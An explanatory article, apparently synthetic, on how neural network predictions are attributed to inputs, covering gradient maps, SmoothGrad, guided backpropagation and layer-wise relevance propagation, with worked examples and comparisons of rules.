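# How neural network predictions are attributed to inputs: gradients, relevance propagation and reference activations

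## What an attribution is and what it should depend on

An attribution method takes a neural network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. If the network classifies photographs, the parts are pixels, and the scores, arranged in the pixels' positions, form an image called a saliency map. Its bright regions should mark the pixels that contributed to an output such as "dog" or "fire engine". *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions that researchers have used such maps to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and to improve a classifier of whale sounds.

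Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) formally define attribution in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and a chosen output $S_c$, an attribution method returns a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$ with one contribution per input feature. A feature's contribution is positive if it raises the output and negative if it lowers it. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found no consensus on this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

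Attributions can disagree even for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues take one that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The rates (1.05, 10) are a reasonable attribution because they show how fast the total grows with each investment. But if the person puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, the investments add 1,050 and 500 to the total, so the first contributes more despite its lower rate. Ancona and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution for a single prediction. They call the rates local, since they describe the effect of small changes around the actual input, and the amounts global, since they compare the input with a baseline, here zero.

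### The network and its backward pass

A neural network is a long formula made of small repeated pieces called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the result $z$ is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. This last step, $\max(0, z)$, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in a feed-forward network each layer receives numbers only from earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class and usually no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A further formula can turn the logits into probabilities, but analyses of attributions mostly use the logits.

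Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a network small enough for anyone to work through by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

The hidden neuron has weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the output neuron has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. For the input (1, 1), the hidden sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 1. For the input (0, 0), the output is 0. When neither input is negative, $y$ equals $i_1 + i_2$ up to a total of 1 and stays at 1 for larger totals. An attribution for (1, 1) therefore has to divide an output of 1 between two inputs, even though either alone would have produced it.

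Larger networks need matrices. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input and collect the weights of layer $l$ in a matrix $W_l$ with one row per neuron. The biases fit into the same matrix if one appends a constant 1 to the layer's input, because the bias is then just the weight on that constant. With $[\cdot]^+$ for a ReLU applied to every entry, a hidden layer computes

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+,$$

which is the notation of Sixt and colleagues, and the logits of a network with $n$ layers are $f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}$. The convolutional layers of image classifiers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture, take the same form, since a convolution is also a matrix multiplication.

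The gradient of logit $k$ lists how fast that logit would rise with a tiny increase in each input. To find it, follow a small change through a single neuron. If the neuron's sum is positive, the change passes through, multiplied by the weight on its connection. If the sum is negative, the ReLU returns zero with or without the change, and nothing passes. A diagonal matrix $M_l$, the mask, records which case holds, with a 1 for every active neuron of layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. The chain rule of calculus then gives the whole gradient as a product:

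$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1} \, W_n^T v_k.$$

Here $T$ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and $v_k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

Evaluating this product from right to left is the backward pass. The vector $v_k$ selects a class. Multiplying by $W_n^T$ gives the weights that lead into that class's logit, one for each neuron of the layer below. The mask $M_{n-1}$ sets the entries of inactive neurons to zero, $W_{n-1}^T$ carries the result to the next layer down, and so on to the input. One forward pass, which determines the masks, and one backward pass are therefore enough to score all the inputs. Covering up features one at a time requires a forward pass for each, which according to Ancona and colleagues can take hours for a single image.

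The methods that came after the plain gradient keep this form but replace some factor in it. Guided backpropagation uses stricter masks, which also remove negative values from the signal as it passes backward. Relevance rules that count only positive contributions replace the transposed weights with non-negative matrices. Integrated gradients keeps the weights, takes its masks from a series of inputs between a reference and the actual input, and averages the results. Ancona and colleagues proved the correspondence for two more methods. They wrote the gradient as a sum over all routes from an input to the output, where each route contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinear steps. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation replaces each slope with the ratio of the step's output to its input, then multiplies the result by the input feature. The simpler form of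 DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in the step's output to the change in its input, both measured relative to their values at a reference input.

### Class, later layers and faithfulness

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to explanation methods for climate scientists, sets two separate minimum requirements for a designer's choice of replacements: the explanation of an input should change when the model changes, and it should change when one asks about a different class. Later-layer sensitivity means that an attribution changes when the parameters of the layers nearest the output change. Class sensitivity means that the attributions for two classes differ when the network and input stay the same. Faithfulness is a different property, the agreement between the scores and what the output does when someone alters or removes inputs. In their study of satellite and aerial images,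 *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) measure faithfulness with one group of metrics and use two tests from another group for changed parameters and changed classes.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes shows why the distinctions matter. Let the hidden neurons be $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and let the logits be $f_A = h_1$ and $f_B = 3h_2$. The input (2, 1) gives logits of 2 and 3, so the prediction is B. Exchanging the two rows of the last weight matrix gives $f_A = 3h_2$ and $f_B = h_1$. The logits become 3 and 2 and the prediction changes to A, although the first layer's weights and activations stay the same.

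A map that uses only the input and the first layer, such as the hidden activations (2, 1), is the same before and after the exchange and the same for both classes, so it cannot show which class won or why. This holds for other numbers too. If the first layer is fixed and at least one hidden neuron is active, the last-layer weights can be chosen to make either class win, so a map that those weights cannot affect is compatible with any prediction. Sixt and colleagues likewise conclude that, for networks of any depth, a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. The exchange does change the gradient, which for class B goes from (0, 3) to (1, 0).

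People understandably conflate class sensitivity with later-layer sensitivity. In a backward pass, the class normally enters only through $v_k$, which selects a row of the last weight matrix. Choosing another class and changing the last layer's weights therefore both feed a different vector into the rest of the chain. If the remaining factors turn every incoming vector into nearly the same map, both sensitivities disappear.

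Dependence on the last layer and class sensitivity can still occur separately. Adding the gradients of the two logits in the original network gives the map (1, 3) for either class. Changing the weight of 3 to 5 changes the map to (1, 5), so it depends on the last layer but has no class sensitivity. Conversely, a rule that listed the hidden activations in order for class A and in reverse for class B would separate the classes without using any last-layer weights. Two classes should also sometimes have the same map. If $f_A = h_1$ and $f_B = 2h_1$, both logits depend only on $x_1$, and their maps should be identical once they are on a common scale.

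*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that an attribution should depend on the network's parameters. The parameters hold what the network learned from its data, so a map that does not respond to them cannot help find what went wrong in the learning. The gradient of the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ meets this requirement, because it is $(w_1, w_2)$ and changes whenever the weights do. For contrast, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without using a network, and its output looked strikingly like that of some attribution methods.

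A map can depend on the parameters and still be wrong. In the original two-class network, setting $x_1$ to zero leaves $f_B$ at 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero reduces it to 0. The drops are (0, 3), which here match the gradient. Suppose a faulty program computes the gradient and then swaps its two entries, so that class B receives (3, 0) and class A receives (0, 1). The swapped map changes with the weights whenever the gradient does, and it separates the classes equally well, but for class B it gives all the credit to $x_1$, whose removal leaves $f_B$ unchanged. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that even maps of random, uninformative values easily score well on tests that randomize the later layers and reward a map for changing.

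Removing inputs, which seems the more direct check, is difficult on real images because something has to replace the removed pixels. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a farmland image with a black rectangle, the classifier's confidence that the image showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. A network's responses to images unlike those it was trained on are poor evidence of how it processed the original.

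### The missing ground truth

For most trained networks, there is no known correct attribution to compare a result against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the right label in the world, and the features that actually influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. An attribution is meant to identify the second. A box that a person has drawn around a dog in an image therefore can't show whether an attribution is correct, because the network may have relied on the grass.

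Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. They argue that ground truth is lacking because establishing it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. As a result, inspecting a strange attribution map does not settle whether the network relied on something strange or the method failed. Sixt and colleagues suspect that serious faults in popular methods went unnoticed for years partly because it was always possible to blame the network.

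Some researchers have built test cases in which the correct attribution is known. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) describes a convolutional classifier built by hand, without training, so that the correct attribution could be derived from its construction. The resulting model is less complex than typical trained ones. Zhou and colleagues trained on datasets they had modified to induce a known answer. Another group made FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures from which one can cleanly delete a beak or a wing and measure the effect on the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended that idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested, all of which treat the network as a black box. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) instead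 proposes a score that needs no correct answer for comparison. These are useful checks on methods, but none of them supplies the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained classifier and an ordinary photograph.

The structure of a backward rule can still be inspected without knowing what the right map would be. Whether the last layer's weights can influence the map depends on the product of matrices in the backward pass, and one can often settle it by proof or by feeding in different vectors at the top and checking whether the map changes. Mucsányi and colleagues treat dependence on the model as necessary but not sufficient for a correct method, and consider a method without it unusable. Several widely used rules turned out to lack it. The question for each rule, from the first gradient maps of 2013 to the methods now used on language models, is therefore which of its structural properties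 let the scores still depend on the layers nearest the output after the signal has passed through all the others.

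## Gradient maps and guided backpropagation, 2013 to 2015

The simplest attribution is the gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a single decision as the gradient of a class probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to a deep network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

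Their argument starts from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ lists the pixel values of an image. The size of each weight then shows how much its pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the linear classifier's weights. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues drew the one with the largest absolute value:

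$$M_{ij} = \max_q |w_{ij,q}|,$$

where $q$ runs over red, green and blue. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the logit a lot, in either direction.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects, although they had trained the network only on image labels. A segmentation program took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then separated the two by colour. The method had an error of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. Large gradients evidently tend to fall on or near the object, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

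### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by its input's value gives a different score, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The gradient is a local slope, like the rates in the investment example, while the product is a share of the output, like the amounts. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and considered the resulting maps a substantial improvement on the gradient alone.

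In a ReLU network the shares add up exactly, provided the biases count as inputs too, as Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) showed in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. For any one input the masks are fixed, so the network acts as a linear function of its inputs and biases, and a linear function is the sum of its coefficients times its inputs:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial b_j}.$$

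Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that the product is always 0 for a pixel with value 0. If 0 stands for black, the map will leave out a black ball on a white background even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which may be the only reason the map looks sharp.

Both the gradient and gradient times input can give large scores to inputs that contain no useful information. Suppose $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s is the signal the network should output and $d$ is a disturbance that affects both inputs. A network that recovers $s$ has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, so its gradient is (1, −1), and $x_2$ scores as high as $x_1$ in absolute value even though it contains no signal. With $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, gradient times input gives 6 and −5. Both attributions correctly describe the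 network, which needs $x_2$ to cancel the disturbance, but they do not show which input contains the signal. Kindermans and colleagues made this argument in general form. When they added increasing noise to images of handwritten digits, the gradient maps stayed fairly stable, while the gradient-times-input maps, which were very crisp on clean digits, deteriorated.

### Saturation and thresholds

Both scores fail on the small network from the previous section, $h = \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and $y = 1 - h$. At (0.4, 0.4) the hidden neuron is active, the gradient is (1, 1), and gradient times input assigns 0.4 of the 0.8 output to each input. At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is inactive, so both scores are 0 for each input, although the inputs produced the whole output of 1. The output has saturated, meaning that it has reached its maximum and small changes to the inputs no longer affect it. Shrikumar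 and colleagues noted in 2017 that removing one input at a time also fails here, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

They also described a failure at the point where a ReLU switches on, where a negligible change in an input can make its score jump. For a single neuron with a bias of −10, $y = \max(0, x - 10)$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 at $x = 9.99$. At $x = 10.01$ the gradient is 1 and gradient times input is 10.01, although the output has risen only to 0.01. The exact sum above still holds, because the bias receives −10, but a saliency map shows only the inputs.

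Both problems arise because the gradient describes the network at one point, where a ReLU's slope can be 0 or 1 regardless of how the neuron's output changed on the way there. To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input.

### Noise in deep networks

On photographs, the more visible problem was noise. Gradient maps of deep classifiers show bright specks scattered over both the object and the background. A network could in principle rely on such scattered pixels, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect gradients to be erratic.

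In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one number as input, one as output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They gave the networks random weights and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

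Their explanation uses the gradient's form as a sum over routes, to which only routes whose neurons are all active contribute. With random weights, different routes contribute uncorrelated amounts, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the routes that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that any two inputs have a quarter in common. The fraction of shared routes then halves with each layer, and for $L$ layers the correlation is

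$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

After ten layers the correlation is below 0.001. It falls more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 even at 100 layers if a residual network also uses batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard range, and scales each layer's own contribution down to a tenth.

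It is uncertain how much of this carries over to saliency maps. The theorem applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Two almost identical images would also share more than a quarter of their active neurons. Smilkov and colleagues supplied some evidence from a trained classifier. They moved gradually from one photograph to another that looked the same to a person, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the classifier labelled every intermediate image correctly.

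If the gradient at a point is erratic, an average over its neighbourhood may be more informative. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values worked best, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. Each copy requires one backward pass. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that the averaged maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They called their explanation of the noise a conjecture, since averaging might help for other reasons, such as a different effect on different textures. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024),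 some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs, which contributes up to 12.62% of inherent noise to SmoothGrad's maps. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) develops a theory of why added noise smooths gradients, and covers two successors, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad.

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps without changing the backward pass. Each map is a true gradient, a product that includes the weights of every layer, so the average can still depend on the last layer and the choice of class.

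### Three ways back through a ReLU

Another way to get cleaner pictures is to change the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the first such method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, about a month before the gradient maps, to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular neuron. Their deconvolutional network starts from that neuron's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse. Many classifiers of the time contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The deconvolutional network returns each value to its original position, which it has recorded in a "switch". It then applies a ReLU to the signal and passes the result through the transposed weights. Zeiler and Fergus included the ReLU because a layer's activations are never negative, so a reconstruction of them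 should not be negative either.

Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with their own and found that the two differ only at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be a neuron's sum in the forward pass, $R$ the signal that reaches its ReLU from above in the backward pass, and $T$ the signal that continues downward. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are

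$$\text{gradient:} \quad T = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\, R$$

$$\text{deconvolutional network:} \quad T = \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\, R$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad T = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\, \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\, R.$$

Guided backpropagation is the work of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who simply applied both masks. For one ReLU, with a forward sum of 2 or −1 and an incoming signal of 3 or −3, the rules pass on these values:

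| Forward sum $z$ | Signal from above $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule. The deconvolutional network ignores whether a neuron was active, so its only information about the input image comes from the pooling switches. They had built a network without pooling, and the deconvolutional method produced no recognisable structure for neurons in its higher layers. Adding the forward mask, which records which neurons were active, makes the result depend on the image again.

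Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient in the second row. Springenberg and colleagues reasoned that a negative signal belongs to a neuron that lowers the activation they wanted to visualise, so it should not pass to lower layers. A pixel can then receive a positive score only if at least one path through active neurons and positive weights connects it to the output. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which used a variant of the method, accordingly interprets its maps as showing evidence for the presence of features.

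Because guided backpropagation removes negative signals, its map can omit inputs that lower the logit. For example, let the logit be $f = h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), which leaves out the effect of $x_2$. Changing the last-layer weight on $h_2$ from −1 to −5 lowers the logit from 1 to −3 and changes the gradient to (1, −5), but the guided map is still (1, 0), as it would be for any negative weight.

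Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network can also assign zero to inputs that raise the output. In the saturation network at (0.4, 0.4), $h$ lowers $y$, and each input raises $y$ by reducing $h$. Multiplying the two negative weights along each path gives the correct gradient, (1, 1). Both methods instead stop the signal of −1 at the hidden ReLU and give each input 0, even though the output has not saturated.

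### Why the clean pictures persuaded

Springenberg and colleagues said that their rule does not compute a true gradient. They presented it as a way to visualise what neurons respond to, and compared it with the alternatives by eye. After training, they replaced some of their network's downsampling with pooling to give the deconvolutional network its switches, and guided backpropagation still gave much sharper images. The late change might have put the deconvolutional network at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network that had used pooling from the start and got a similar result.

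Researchers had no correct map to compare against, so a map that clearly showed the animal and left out the background looked like a better explanation than a cloud of specks. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) saw clear progress from one method to the next and wrote that guided backpropagation offered the "sharpest visualizations of the features important for the classification". They also applied it to four networks, found that the more accurate ones had more sharply focused maps, and thought this helped in understanding the networks' performance. That inference is sound only if the sharpness comes from what the networks had learned.

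Zeiler and Fergus had also run an independent test of the older method by sliding a grey square over photographs. A feature's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in its picture, and they took this as validation of their other pictures. But the test measured what excites a feature, which is not necessarily what decides the class. In one of their examples, the strongest feature responded to the text on a car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

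Smilkov and colleagues also compared how well the methods distinguished between classes. They took images containing two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but seemed to separate the classes least, and they left the reason as an open question. Nie, Zhang and Patel later answered it in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) by proving that, in a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image regardless of the class.

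## Relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, 2015 to 2017

The scores in a guided backpropagation map have no fixed relation to the logit. They form a picture that a person can recognise, but their sum has no meaning. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead treated the logit as a fixed amount and divided it among the pixels:

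$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d.$$

The gradient does not provide such a division, because it gives rates rather than amounts.

### Conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the logit one layer at a time. The chosen output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its logit. Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. If $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share that neuron $i$ receives from neuron $j$ in the layer above, then

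$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The first equation means that a neuron gives away exactly what it has. Together, the two imply that every layer has the same total relevance, a requirement known as conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Each step of this procedure multiplies the relevances by a propagation matrix, $R^{(l)} = Z R^{(l+1)}$. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is the fraction of the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer that goes to neuron $i$ in the earlier one, so conservation requires every column of $Z$ to sum to 1. The product of these matrices across layers maps the logit's relevance to the relevances of the pixels, much as the gradient is a product of masks and transposed weights.

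Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided, so whether a map is informative depends on the rule for dividing it. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and gave a bad example that divides a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. The total is right, but every input receives the same sign as the output, so the map cannot show evidence both for and against the prediction. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) added two cruder examples that also conserve relevance. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns it all to the first pixel.

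### Rules for dividing a neuron's relevance

Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, or the pixel's value in the first layer, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the sum that enters $j$'s ReLU is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the bias. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

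$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

The ReLU needs no rule of its own because the relevance of a neuron's output becomes the relevance of its sum. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) describe LRP-0 as the rule on which nearly all the others build.

Its weakness is the denominator. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become very large. Contributions of 3 and −2.99, for instance, turn a relevance of 1 into shares of 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant $\varepsilon$:

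$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

where the sign of zero counts as positive. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $+$ and $-$ for the positive and negative parts of a number, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for the sums of the positive and negative parts of the contributions and the bias, it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

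This is the notation of Montavon and colleagues. Bach and colleagues added the two terms instead of subtracting them, so the setting now known as "alpha 2, beta 1" appears in their work with a beta of −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive contributions remain, which gives the z+ rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\, R_j.$$

A later variant, the gamma rule, keeps the negative contributions but increases the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. For non-negative activations and no bias, it is

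$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

To compare the rules, take a neuron with a relevance of 1, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2, so that $z_j = 1$:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total | Negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | kept at full size |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | reduced along with the positive |
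| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | fixed at half the positive total |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | reduced relative to the positive |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 1 | discarded |

The epsilon rule is the only one in the table that loses relevance. It multiplies both LRP-0 shares by $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$, which is one half here, so half the relevance is lost. The loss is greatest for neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues found that a large epsilon made maps coarser and less negative. They suspected that nearly balanced neurons produce much of the negative relevance, because LRP-0 turns small sums into large shares of both signs, but they had checked this on only a few images.

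The alpha-beta rule keeps the sign of negative evidence but not its strength relative to the positive evidence. With alpha 2 and beta 1, the positive inputs together always receive 2 times the neuron's relevance, and the negative inputs together receive −1 times it. If the neuron's relevance is 1, contributions of 3 and −0.01 therefore receive 2 and −1, the same as contributions of 3 and −2. Bach and colleagues defended limiting the negative shares on the grounds that a ReLU neuron is active only when its positive inputs outweigh its negative ones.

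Under the z+ rule, every share has the same sign as the relevance it came from, so a positive logit never produces a negative pixel score. Negative weights still affect the activations in the forward pass, but the propagation matrices omit them. Sixt and colleagues proved in 2020 that multiplying many of these non-negative matrices makes the resulting map nearly independent of the later layers. The gamma rule equals LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches z+ as $\gamma$ grows.

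### LRP-0 is gradient times input

Despite its different starting point, LRP-0 leads back to a method from the previous section. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that, in a ReLU network, it gives the same scores as gradient times input. The proof shows that each neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the logit $f$ with respect to that activation:

$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

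This holds at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for one layer, and consider the layer below. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel:

$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

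An inactive neuron passes on no relevance because its activation is zero, just as its gradient is zero in backpropagation. Applying the chain rule layer by layer down to the pixels then gives $R_d = x_d\, \partial f / \partial x_d$. The cancellation also removes the problem of small denominators, because a ReLU neuron with a tiny sum has a correspondingly tiny activation, and its relevance shrinks with it. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that this product can therefore be computed without division.

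The proof requires the bias to be part of $z_j$. The bias then receives the fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the neuron's relevance, just as an input would, so relevance is conserved only if the biases' shares are counted along with the inputs'. Bach and colleagues allowed for redistributing the bias's share among the inputs. For the neuron $\max(0, x - 10)$ at $x = 10.01$, gradient times input gave the input a score of 10.01. If the input instead receives all of the neuron's relevance, its score equals the output, 0.01. This avoids the jump at the threshold, but the score is no longer gradient times input.

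Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 scores can depend on the weights of every layer, as the gradient does, but they are also zero wherever the gradient is zero. In the small saturated network, with $h = \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and $y = 1 - h$, the input (1, 1) gives $h = 0$ and $y = 1$. The hidden neuron contributes nothing to the output's sum, so the entire relevance of 1 goes to the output neuron's bias and both inputs receive 0.

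At (0.4, 0.4) the hidden neuron is active, and LRP-0 works. The hidden neuron contributes −0.2 to the output of 0.8, so its relevance is −0.2. Each input contributes −0.4 to the hidden sum of 0.2 and therefore receives $(-0.4 / 0.2) \times (-0.2) = 0.4$. The z+ rule discards the hidden neuron's negative contribution at the first step and gives both inputs 0. Guided backpropagation makes the same error on this network.

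### The first tests, on digits and photographs

Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each that reached 99.2% accuracy. They coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1, so blank areas could receive relevance too. In an image of a 4, the blank gap at the top counted as evidence for a 4 and against a 9, which would have a stroke there.

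To check the maps, they flipped the sign of pixels in order of their scores and ran the altered images through the network. The score for the true class fell quickly when they began with the highest-scoring pixels, and much more slowly when they began with pixels scored near zero. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. They also used the map for a wrong class, flipping the pixels that counted most strongly against that class. At some stages this made the network classify 3s as 8s, but for images of 4s it raised the score for 9 only moderately.

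This experiment was an early measurement of faithfulness, and it supports the maps of digits. Those maps came from LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient times input for a ReLU network. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, which Bach and colleagues used for photographs, are faithful.

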